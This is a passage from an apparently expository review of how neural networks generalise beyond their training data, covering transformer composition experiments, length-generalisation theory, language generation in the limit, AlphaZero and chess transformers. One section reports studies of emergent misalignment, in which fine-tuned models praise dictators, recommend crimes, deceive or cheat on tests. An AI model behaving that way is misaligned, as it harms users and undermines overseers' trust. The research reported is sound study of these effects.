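The score fell from 30.5% to about 10% even though the test inputs stayed within the support of the training distribution. This drop is avoidable, since the model trained on balanced data scored about 19% everywhere.

The second experiment did test the models outside the support of the training distribution. When the hidden programs had familiar structures but behaved in ways unlike any in training, the models solved 13.1%, the same share as in the comparison test on familiar behaviour. When the programs had unfamiliar structures, the success rate fell by just under a third, from 18.8% to 13.0%.

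Voigt and colleagues describe the models' method as "fuzzy behavioral retrieval". Part of their evidence is that, after a distribution shift, the problems the models solved tended to be closer to a training example than those they failed. The recombination view predicts this, but it would also be true of a student who had learned the subject imperfectly. The models also had to write each program in one go, without chain of thought or a chance to test it.

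### Experiments in which transformers recover a missing rule

Gray designed an experiment in which similarity to the training examples leads to the wrong answer. It uses a cellular automaton whose rule makes a cell 1 if the cell and its two neighbours include an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells, and Gray hid the outputs for one pattern throughout training.

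Suppose the hidden pattern is 101, which gives 0. The patterns that differ from it in one cell are 001, 111 and 100, and they all give 1. Changing one cell of any pattern changes its answer, so a method that copies the nearest example is always wrong. Gray proves that several more sophisticated methods based on similarity also fail for this reason.

A two-layer transformer nevertheless recovered the missing entry in 47 of 60 runs. It could do so because it had to predict several steps ahead. A wrong guess about the hidden output at one step caused errors in neighbouring cells at the next, where the training data showed the right answer. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that the missing entry is undetermined after one step of data but completely determined after two.

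This answers the strongest version of the recombination view, that transformers can only predict by similarity. But the experiment relied on an unusual training method that used the model's own uncertain predictions as the input for the next step. Training was also unreliable. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded with 50 passes through the data instead of 220.

The transformer had worked out a fact that its data implied without ever stating it, which the data processing inequality allows.

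Gray's other experiment used chains of two operations on integers. When one of the 49 possible pairs of operations was left out of training, the transformer got 41.8% right on that pair on average, compared with 4.3% for the best method based on similarity. In the letter puzzles, Zhao and colleagues' models got essentially nothing right on the missing chain. One likely reason for the difference is that Gray's models saw 48 other pairs during training while Zhao's saw three, although the two experiments differ in many other ways. In Gray's experiment, removing the intermediate steps from training roughly halved accuracy on the four pairs examined closely.

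### How two layers combine to copy a new pattern

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, looked inside transformers for a mechanism that could explain success on new inputs. They focused on induction heads, parts of the network that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", an induction head raises the probability of "C".

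This takes two attention layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so C's record shows that it came after B. When B appears again, the second layer uses that record to find C and copies it. The procedure doesn't depend on what A, B and C are, so it also works for tokens that have never appeared together.

In Zhong's account of the experiment, a small transformer first learned only which tokens were common. That helped a little on familiar data but not on sequences with different token frequencies and longer repeated patterns. Then its accuracy rose suddenly on both. At the same moment, the information the first layer writes began to line up with what the second layer reads.

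The researchers also removed induction heads from more than ten existing language models. In one test, the model reads that two people had an argument and that one of them then spoke to someone, and it must name the other person. Removing the heads reduced accuracy only slightly when the people had ordinary names, but sharply when strings of punctuation replaced the names. Zhong interprets this to mean that models rely on memorised facts for familiar text and combine them with general copying procedures for unfamiliar text. On this account, a transformer gets beyond its training distribution by combining parts.

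### Why comparison works where composition fails

The same network design can succeed at one kind of reasoning and fail at another. In 2024 Boshi Wang and colleagues trained transformers on facts about made-up people and things, and continued long after the models had memorised the training examples. A network trained this long sometimes suddenly starts to do well on new examples, which researchers call grokking.

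One task was composition. From "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth's employer is Carl", the model had to answer who employs Ann's mother, without writing out any intermediate steps. The other was comparison, such as deciding which of two people is older from their ages. For both tasks, the training data contained all the basic facts, but some facts never appeared as part of a two-fact question.

After grokking, the models could answer new two-fact questions when they had already used the facts in other two-fact questions. They could also use facts that had never appeared in a two-fact question, but only in the comparison task.

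Wang and colleagues explain this by the order in which the model looks up facts. For composition, the early layers look up Ann's mother and the later layers look up Beth's employer, so a fact needed for the second step must be stored in the later layers. Training stores it there only if the training examples include that fact as a second step. For comparison, the model looks up both ages in parallel in the early layers, where all the basic facts are available.

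So the models had learned a general procedure for composition but could not apply it to facts stored in the wrong layers. If a model writes down the intermediate answer, "Beth", before continuing, the second lookup starts again from the first layer and can reach those facts. The failure is therefore specific to transformers answering in a single pass and does not show a limit on what the data can teach.

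### Which algorithms carry over to longer inputs

Length generalisation has the most developed theory, because researchers can ask exactly which procedures a transformer could use at every length. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so unless it writes out intermediate steps, it must process a thousand digits in the same number of stages as ten.

Researchers study this with small programming languages whose instructions match what transformer layers can do. In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed one called RASP-L, which leaves out operations that seem hard for transformers to learn, such as complicated arithmetic on positions. They conjectured that a transformer will tend to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. In their experiments, transformers trained to find the most common token in a list generalised to longer inputs, but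 those trained on ordinary addition did not. The connection remains a conjecture supported by experiments, although Voigt and colleagues describe it as proved.

A related language, C-RASP, has led to theorems. Its programs can count how many earlier tokens meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, a program can decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s by counting both and checking which count is larger, and the same program works for ten digits or ten thousand.

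No C-RASP program can decide whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. The difficulty is that attention averages over tokens. Changing one digit in a string of n digits always changes the answer but moves the average by only 1/n, so the network has to detect a difference of 0.1 at ten digits and 0.001 at a thousand. Weights that separate odd from even at ten digits will generally not do so at a thousand.

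Xinting Huang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under idealised conditions, transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a C-RASP program can solve. Their learner sees the correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2 and chooses the transformer that fits them and is simplest by a particular measure. For every large enough n, this transformer is correct up to length n, twice the length it trained on. But the theorem does not establish how large n must be, or that gradient descent would find this transformer.

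They also proved that the transformers in the theorem can't copy arbitrary strings at every length. Suppose one person sees the first half of an input and another sees the second half. For these transformers, the first person needs to send only about log n bits for the second to work out the rest of the output, but copying an arbitrary string of n bits would require sending n bits. The same reasoning rules out addition. The networks that went from forty-digit to hundred-digit sums used special position encodings and labels that marked matching digits, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

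Transformers can solve a much larger class of problems when they write out intermediate steps. To find out whether 1011 contains an odd number of 1s, a model can write a running answer after each digit: odd, odd, even, odd. Each answer depends only on the previous answer and the next digit, so the model has only four cases to learn, though it must also learn to keep its place. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers allowed a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

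That theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Zhao and colleagues' models wrote out their steps and still failed on strings one letter longer than those they were trained on.

### More combinations than any corpus can hold

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal argued in 2023 that large language models must be able to combine skills in new ways, because no corpus could contain all the combinations. If there are 1,000 basic skills, such as using a metaphor or spotting a fallacy, they can form about 8 trillion groups of five. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 150 billion passages of 100 tokens, so if each passage used exactly five skills, the corpus could cover at most 2% of the groups.

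The conclusion depends on how many skills a passage uses. If each passage used ten skills, it would contain 252 groups of five, and the same corpus could in principle cover every group. But the number of possible groups grows very quickly with group size, so such a corpus could cover less than one in a million groups of eight.

Arora and Goyal also predicted that, under their assumptions, a model ten times larger should handle groups of 2k skills as well as the smaller model handled groups of k. They derived this from the observed fall in loss as models grow and the assumption that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills. In real texts, the mix of skills is not random. For example, legal reasoning appears with contracts far more often than with nursery rhymes.

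Later that year, Arora, Goyal and others put the idea into practice with a test called Skill-Mix. A few skills and a topic are picked at random, and the model must write a short text on the topic that uses all the skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and the researchers estimated that it could not have seen most of those combinations in training. One weakness is that language models did much of the grading, and they may give credit for a skill that is barely present.

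The counting argument rules out a model that only looks up finished combinations. It doesn't show how the model combines the parts, or that every combination is equally easy. Liu and colleagues' transformer had seen each length of repeating sequence many times but still did poorly on pairs missing from its training data.

Whether a new combination counts as going beyond the data depends on the size of the parts. If a model can only rearrange whole paragraphs or standard solutions, it can produce little that is new. If the parts are words, recombination is hardly a restriction. Ord remarks that one could explain Darwin's theory of evolution using only words from the King James Bible, although the theory is not in the Bible. Similarly, every formal proof combines axioms and rules of inference that mathematicians already know.

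The experiments suggest that the parts a transformer can recombine are often larger than single words or steps, and that varied training data and written intermediate steps make these parts smaller. A model that can produce any arrangement of smaller parts still needs a way to choose among them, because most are useless. If a proof allows ten possible moves at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible fifty-step sequences.

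## What a perfect fit to the training data leaves undecided

Even if a transformer can combine small parts in any order, next-token training guides which order it uses only for sequences that the training distribution can produce. The loss does not depend on what the model does outside the distribution's support, so an ideal transformer's behaviour there is undetermined until someone specifies its inductive bias.

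### Zero divided by zero

Suppose the training distribution produces only strings of a's followed by the same number of b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Computer scientists write this language as aⁿbⁿ. The probability of the next token after a given beginning, or prefix, is

P(token | prefix) = P(prefix followed by token) / P(prefix)

After aab the next token must be b, so the two probabilities on the right are equal and the answer is 1. But no string in the language begins with bbaab, so for that prefix the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

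Reizinger and colleagues use this language to show how much a perfect fit to the training data leaves undecided. Each string in the language has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt bbaab already breaks the ordering rule, but a model can still make the counts equal by adding one a.

Many models fit this training distribution perfectly but would continue the string bbaab differently. One model, once a b has appeared, might keep adding whichever letter has appeared less often until the counts are equal, so it would add an a. Another might match the latest run of a's with the same number of b's, so it would add a b. A third might stop as soon as there are at least as many b's as a's, so it would add nothing. All three can give each string in the language the same probability as the source does, so their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source is zero. More training data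 would not help to choose between them, because the source never produces bbaab.

Human text may give every possible prefix some probability. A perfect fit would then determine every prediction, but a nearly perfect fit would not. Suppose one document in a billion contains a certain kind of puzzle, always followed by the correct solution. A model that gives that solution a probability of 1% has an extra loss of 6.64 bits on that document. This raises its average loss by less than seven billionths of a bit per document, which is too little to notice.

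Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result about in-context learning. They start with a distribution that gives the right answer when a prompt contains enough examples to identify the task. They then construct a second distribution that swaps the two most likely answers after certain long prompts. The second distribution gets those prompts wrong, yet its divergence from the first can be as small as one likes because such long prompts are so rare.

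### What trained networks do with a broken rule

Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on aⁿbⁿ strings, in which all the a's come first and are followed by an equal number of b's. When given prompts that broke the order rule, it still made the counts equal 43.7% of the time. They also trained one version with extra data that encouraged this behaviour and another with data that discouraged it. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss, but they followed the counting rule at very different rates.

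*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to six artificial languages and several types of network. Each prompt broke one rule of the language, and the table shows the percentage of finished strings that obeyed the other rule. "Chance" is the score for picking every token at random. The LSTM and xLSTM are recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a running memory. Mamba also keeps a running memory but updates it differently.

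| Training language | Rule still possible to obey | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any string with an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 59.1 | 44.5 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 6.7 |
| aⁿbⁿ | Equal counts | 15.4 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 65.7 |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | Brackets pair up and nest | 12.7 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 98.0 |
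| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Equal counts | 0.3 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 18.7 |
| Paired brackets and parentheses, nested or not | Brackets pair up | 12.7 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 98.0 |

The networks' test losses were close to one another on each language, so the loss would not have predicted these differences. On aⁿbⁿ, the transformer had a slightly higher loss than the other three networks but followed the counting rule most often. (A simple linear model, which the table leaves out, could not learn the languages at all.)

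The transformer's low scores on the first two languages partly reflect a failure to learn those languages. Both languages require telling odd from even, which is hard for transformers, and the transformer often broke the rule on familiar prompts too. The figures are each network's best during training, averaged over only five runs, and some varied widely from run to run.

The test also assumes that equal counts is the right rule for the model to follow. A model that matched b's to the latest run of a's would complete bbaab as bbaabb and fail, even though its rule fits the training data equally well. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that they began without a principled reason to call their preferred behaviour rational.

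They propose one by adapting Solomonoff's predictor. Their ideal learner considers every program i that can predict the next token after any prefix, and averages the predictions:

p(token | prompt, D) = Σ wᵢ(D) pᵢ(token | prompt)

As in Solomonoff's version, the weight wᵢ is higher for shorter programs and for those that fit the training data D, but here the test prompt does not affect the weights. So if the equal-counts rule has a shorter program than the rule that stops once there are enough b's, it keeps its advantage even after infinitely many training strings. In Solomonoff's original setting, the predictor continues to learn from the sequence it is tested on, so the data eventually outweigh the initial preference for shorter programs.

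Mészáros and colleagues found some evidence that real transformers have a similar preference. A transformer trained on aⁿbⁿ first learned to put a's before b's, which they argue is the simpler rule, and only later to make the counts equal. But *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) leaves open whether the bias of neural networks extends to all short programs, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which a preference for simple functions makes networks generalise worse.

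### A bound that permits success and failure

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution, the source, will work on another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then has to work for a new user. For every classifier h in a class H, they prove that

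target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d(source, target) + λ

The source error is how often h is wrong on new data from the training distribution. The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. If the new user wants exactly the messages that everyone else calls spam, λ is large and no single filter will suit both the new user and everyone else.

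To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

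The bound may guarantee little, as the problem of deciding when to end a string shows. Let H contain the rules "stop when the counts are equal" and "stop when there are at least as many b's as a's". The source consists of beginnings of aⁿbⁿ strings. The target consists of prompts with more b's than a's, such as bbaab, where we define continuing as correct. Both rules have a source error of 0, and λ is 0 because the equal-counts rule is right on both source and target. But the rules give the same answers on the source and opposite answers on the target, so ½d is 1. For both rules, the bound therefore guarantees only that the target error is at most 1, although the actual error is 0 for the equal-counts rule and 1 for the other.

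Removing the second rule from H leaves only one classifier, so there can be no disagreement. The divergence d is therefore 0, and the bound guarantees a target error of 0 even though the source and target still have no strings in common. In the bound that Zhao and colleagues proved for chain-of-thought reasoning, two distributions that do not overlap always have the largest possible divergence. In the present bound, the divergence also depends on which hypotheses the learner can consider, so a strong enough inductive bias can guarantee success outside the support. Whether that bias is the right one depends on λ, which nobody can calculate without knowing the correct answers on the target.

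### Producing a language without identifying it

The problem remains even without probabilities. In 1967 Mark Gold studied a learner that sees example sentences from an unknown language but never sees sentences marked as wrong. The learner has a list of candidate languages. An opponent chooses the true one and presents its sentences in any order, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each example the learner names a candidate, and it succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right one.

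A simplified version of an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) uses integers instead of sentences. The candidate languages are "all integers from 0 up", "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on, plus "all integers". The opponent lists 0, 1, 2 and onwards until the learner guesses "from 0 up", then adds −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 up", and so on. If the learner fails to make the next guess, the opponent keeps listing upwards forever, and the learner never identifies the language. If the learner always makes the next guess, the opponent eventually lists every integer, and the learner never settles on an answer.

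Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, stresses that this argument applies to every learner, whatever its biases or memory. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages relate to one another, and any single language is trivial to learn if it is the only candidate. Johnson notes that the theorem is commonly misread as showing that complicated grammars are unlearnable.

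A bias can still determine which candidates the learner gets right. A learner that always guesses the smallest candidate set containing the examples will identify every "from −k up" set but never "all integers", while one that always guesses "all integers" will be right only when that is the correct set.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan set an easier task. From some point on, their generator must produce only new strings that belong to the language, but it does not have to name the language. With the integers, it can name a number larger than any it has seen. They prove that a generator can succeed for any list of infinite languages, even if the list is infinite.

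At step t, their generator takes the first t candidates and keeps those that contain every string it has seen. Among these, it finds the last one that is contained in all the earlier ones, and outputs a new string from it.

Suppose the true language is fiftieth on the list. If any of the 49 languages before it lacks some of its strings, the opponent must eventually show one of those strings, which rules that language out. After that, every surviving earlier candidate contains the whole true language. The generator's chosen candidate is therefore either the true language or a part of it, so everything the generator outputs is valid, although it can't detect that it has reached this point.

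The theorem refutes any general claim that a learner given only examples can do no more than repeat them. However, it shows what is possible in principle, not whether a transformer would learn this procedure. It assumes that the true language is on the list, and for infinite lists it sets no limit on how many examples the generator will need.

### Valid strings and missing regions

A generator can be valid but very narrow. One that always names a larger integer never produces a negative number, even when the language contains all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method can also end up generating from a thinner and thinner part of the language, and they left open whether validity requires this narrowing.

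*Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) showed that it need not be, with an algorithm whose outputs always make up a positive fraction of the true language, measured along a fixed ordering of the strings, like a ranking by importance. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), the best possible guarantee is one half, because the opponent reveals one string for each one the generator produces, and the generator gets no credit for repeating it. The opponent can therefore take about half of the strings even if the generator knows the language.

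A generator that covers half of the strings overall can still leave large gaps, such as a topic it omits entirely. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) requires good coverage in every sufficiently large region. If the strings lie along a line, the best guaranteed coverage can be anywhere from zero to one half, depending on the candidate languages. A single generator can achieve the best guarantee for every candidate.

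This can fail in two or more dimensions, which matters because language models represent text as points in a space with many dimensions. A generator that covers one candidate language as well as possible may have to cover another less well. The theorem holds even with unlimited computation, so a better algorithm cannot remove the conflict. The designer must choose which languages to favour before knowing which one is true.

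### Insecure code, bird names and health advice

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small specialised dataset, shows what can happen when data leave most behaviour undecided. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code. It gave such misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

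The fine-tuning examples fit "write insecure code, but otherwise behave as before" and "be malicious" equally well. They contain no answers to questions about ruling the world, so the fine-tuning loss does not directly penalise either a malicious answer or an ordinary one. Much of the inductive bias that favours one over the other comes from the model's earlier training.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. It also appeared after reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer. Because a score carries much less information than a written example, the researchers suggested that the broad behaviour was already easy to reach from what the model had learned. They identified an internal feature associated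 with toxic characters, and strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Training a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples reversed the change.

It is less clear why training favours the broad solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. No schedule clearly improved behaviour on other topics without raising the training loss. They also cite an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one.

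Before fine-tuning a model, Nadaf located the part of its internal activity that distinguished reckless speakers from cautious ones, then blocked that part during fine-tuning. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size made no difference. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it did not separate that behaviour from the misalignment. The insecure-code contrast also did not reappear in Nadaf's smaller model, where the educational version led to 4.5–8.0% misaligned answers and the insecure version to 1.8–5.2%.

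Side effects like these need not be malicious. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes another experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training a model on outdated bird names led it to behave as if it were in the nineteenth century, even beyond the subject of birds.

They can also be beneficial. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. When the training examples covered many subjects, the model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests outside the training data. When the examples came only from conversations about health, the model still improved on tests in other areas, including tests of deception and of cheating to get a high score.

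Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the same bad medical advice. The model given the beneficial training held up somewhat better on health questions and far better on tests of behaviour in other areas. The same data therefore had different effects outside medicine, depending on each model's earlier training. The other model had received no reinforcement learning at all, so the experiment does not show how much of the protection came from the beneficial examples.

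## What game-playing systems show

It is often hard to say where a language model's abilities come from, because nobody can list everything it absorbed in training. Board games are simpler. The complete rules fit on a few pages, a program can determine who won, and a system can start from random weights with no examples. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) this way. It is an obvious counterexample to the claim that a system can only give back what people put into it, and it is simple enough to count the bits that went in.

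### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network with two outputs. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), where 0 is a draw.

Before each move, AlphaZero explores continuations with a tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. It favours moves that the network gives a high probability, moves that did well in earlier simulations, and moves it has rarely tried. The network then estimates the value of the new position, and the search uses that estimate to update the average value of each move that led there.

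During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to capturing a pawn and 0.05 to a quiet rook move. If the search finds that the capture loses the queen a few moves later, it might run only 40 simulations on the capture and 600 on the rook move. The search probabilities are then 0.05 for the capture and 0.75 for the rook move, and AlphaZero draws its move from these.

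AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends, and then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, πₐ is the search's probability and pₐ is the network's. The last term keeps the weights θ small. If the network's estimate was 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64. The second term pushes the network's probability for the rook move from 0.05 towards 0.75. In the next game the search starts from better guesses, so it runs fewer simulations of bad moves.

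### Matches against the strongest programs

For chess, 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated 44 million games in nine hours. That figure is consistent with the other published numbers, because at one move per chip every 40 milliseconds, the chips would make about four billion moves in that time, or roughly 92 per game, counting both players' moves.

The 2017 paper reported 100-game matches with one minute per move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver et al., 2018) reported longer matches with three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move.

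| Game | Self-play games (2017) | Training time | Opponent | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | Won 91.2% |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours (13 days in the 2018 version) | AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | Won 61% |

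Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that combined very fast search with rules of thumb from human experts. AlphaGo Zero was DeepMind's own earlier Go program. The programs ran on different hardware, so the chess result is not a pure comparison of methods. But AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won the match when it had a tenth of the thinking time. (Stockfish has since added a neural network of its own and is again the strongest chess engine.)

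### Counting the bits

Very little information went into the chess run from outside. The rules and the learning method each fit in a short program. Each game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The results of 44 million games therefore carry at most 70 million bits, or about nine megabytes. The search probabilities πₐ contain far more data, but AlphaZero computes them from the rules and its own network.

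An observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing even from the 70 million bits. Such an observer could work backwards from every finished position and find the best move in every other position, using only the rules. Given the training program and its random numbers, it could also predict every one of the 44 million games. For AlphaZero, the earlier bound on Kolmogorov complexity becomes

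K(weights) ≤ K(rules) + K(training program) + r + c

where r is the number of random bits the run used and c is a small constant. A pseudorandom generator can replace those random bits with a short seed. On hardware that repeats a calculation exactly, the right-hand side could then be much less than 70 million bits.

The random numbers don't explain the skill either. Silver and colleagues report that independent training runs reached similar strength, although each run played different games.

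The conservation argument is correct about all of this, but it has almost no bearing on how well AlphaZero plays. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions and shogi about 10⁷¹. A machine that checked a billion billion chess positions every second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years to check them all once, so in practice a player can know the rules without knowing how to play well.

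### Search and feedback

Most of the skill therefore comes from computation, and the contribution of search can be measured. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) reports a tournament among chess programs in which AlphaZero, running 400 simulations per move, had a rating of 2470 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Without search, a version that played the network's most probable move was rated 1777, and one that relied on the network's value estimates was rated 1992. By the Elo formula, the full program should score about 98% against the first version and 94% against the second.

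AlphaZero's search produces better moves than its network alone, so the network can improve by imitating the search. By contrast, when a model trains on samples of its own output, the best possible successor is an exact copy.

Search alone would not be enough, because the values from a random network are arbitrary. The only reliable signal comes from finished games, where the rules determine the winner. The network can first learn to recognise positions where the game is about to end, and then positions that lead to those. If every result were random, including those reached during search, the same amount of computation would produce no skill at chess.

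### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero independently discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings and played each of them often at some stage of training. At least part of the opening knowledge that people built up over centuries could therefore be derived from the rules of chess.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, investigated whether AlphaZero had also learned things that people did not know. They searched its internal activity for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept the patterns that carried information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and that another AI system could learn from examples. They then turned these "concepts" into chess puzzles for four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700.

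Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's answers to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero planned to push the pawn in front of its own king, which exposes the king but gains space and opens lines of attack. A grandmaster who had missed this plan called the push "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards. The player who studied another concept, which involved valuing space over material, did not learn it. That player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

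The percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from easier puzzles. The low initial scores are better evidence that the ideas were new, since some of the best players in the world missed three quarters of the puzzles.

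Schut and colleagues note that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against usual human principles. In that sense AlphaZero was recombining ideas that humans already knew, although nobody had given it those ideas.

### What the counterexample covers

AlphaZero is a counterexample to the claim that a system needs new human data to gain new skill. People supplied the rules, the network design and the learning method, but none of these contains any openings or plans. The skill was implicit in the rules only as the factors of RSA-896 are implicit in that number, and the same is true of every human discovery about chess.

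AlphaZero is a poor model of a transformer that learns from a fixed body of text. It generates its own training data by playing against itself, so its training distribution changes as it improves. A network trained only on games from the first few minutes would see almost random play and could not test the moves missing from those games. AlphaZero can try any legal move, and the rules always give a correct result. By the end of training, the positions in a high-level game are close to those in its own recent games, so its strength does not show that it generalises to unfamiliar ones. It also used a convolutional network rather than a transformer.

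Evidence about passive prediction has to come from systems that learn from a dataset someone else has fixed.

### A board inferred from lists of moves

Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on records of games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any enemy discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes the network as having eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. The network reads a list of moves and predicts the next one, without being given the rules or any description of the board.

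A move such as "A4" does not record which discs it flipped, and the same disc may change colour several times during a game. Predicting legal moves therefore requires keeping track of the discs. The original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), found that the network's internal activity contains a representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered position.

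In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. They matched the models' internal features to the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples. The different models had learned similar features.

The moves fully determine the board, so Othello-GPT gained no information in Shannon's sense. But it did recover the hidden board state from the moves alone, which counts against the idea that next-token predictors learn only which tokens tend to follow which. Imitation also limited what it learned, because the main training games consisted of random legal moves. These trained it to play legally, but not to win.

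### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much skill a transformer can learn from a fixed dataset. They collected positions from ten million online chess games between people and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending at most 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the transformer rates each legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without looking ahead.

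The transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it could not have looked up most of the answers. When it estimated that each of its five best moves had more than a 99% chance of winning, Stockfish chose among them, because the transformer otherwise tended to switch between winning plans instead of finishing the game.

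Against other programs, the transformer's rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data. The transformer had learned a fast but weaker approximation of Stockfish's search that works on new positions. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether a larger model would close the gap.

The training signal could also carry much more information than AlphaZero's. Each estimate took one of 128 values and so could carry up to seven bits, for a total of up to about 107 billion bits, compared with AlphaZero's 70 million. The dataset contained the results of searches Stockfish had already done, which shows that a passive learner can benefit from the computation used to produce its data, even when it does none of that computation itself.

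### Positions that training could never produce

New positions from ordinary games still belong to the training distribution. The rating of a smaller, nine-million-parameter model from the same study fell from 2054 to 1539 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start.

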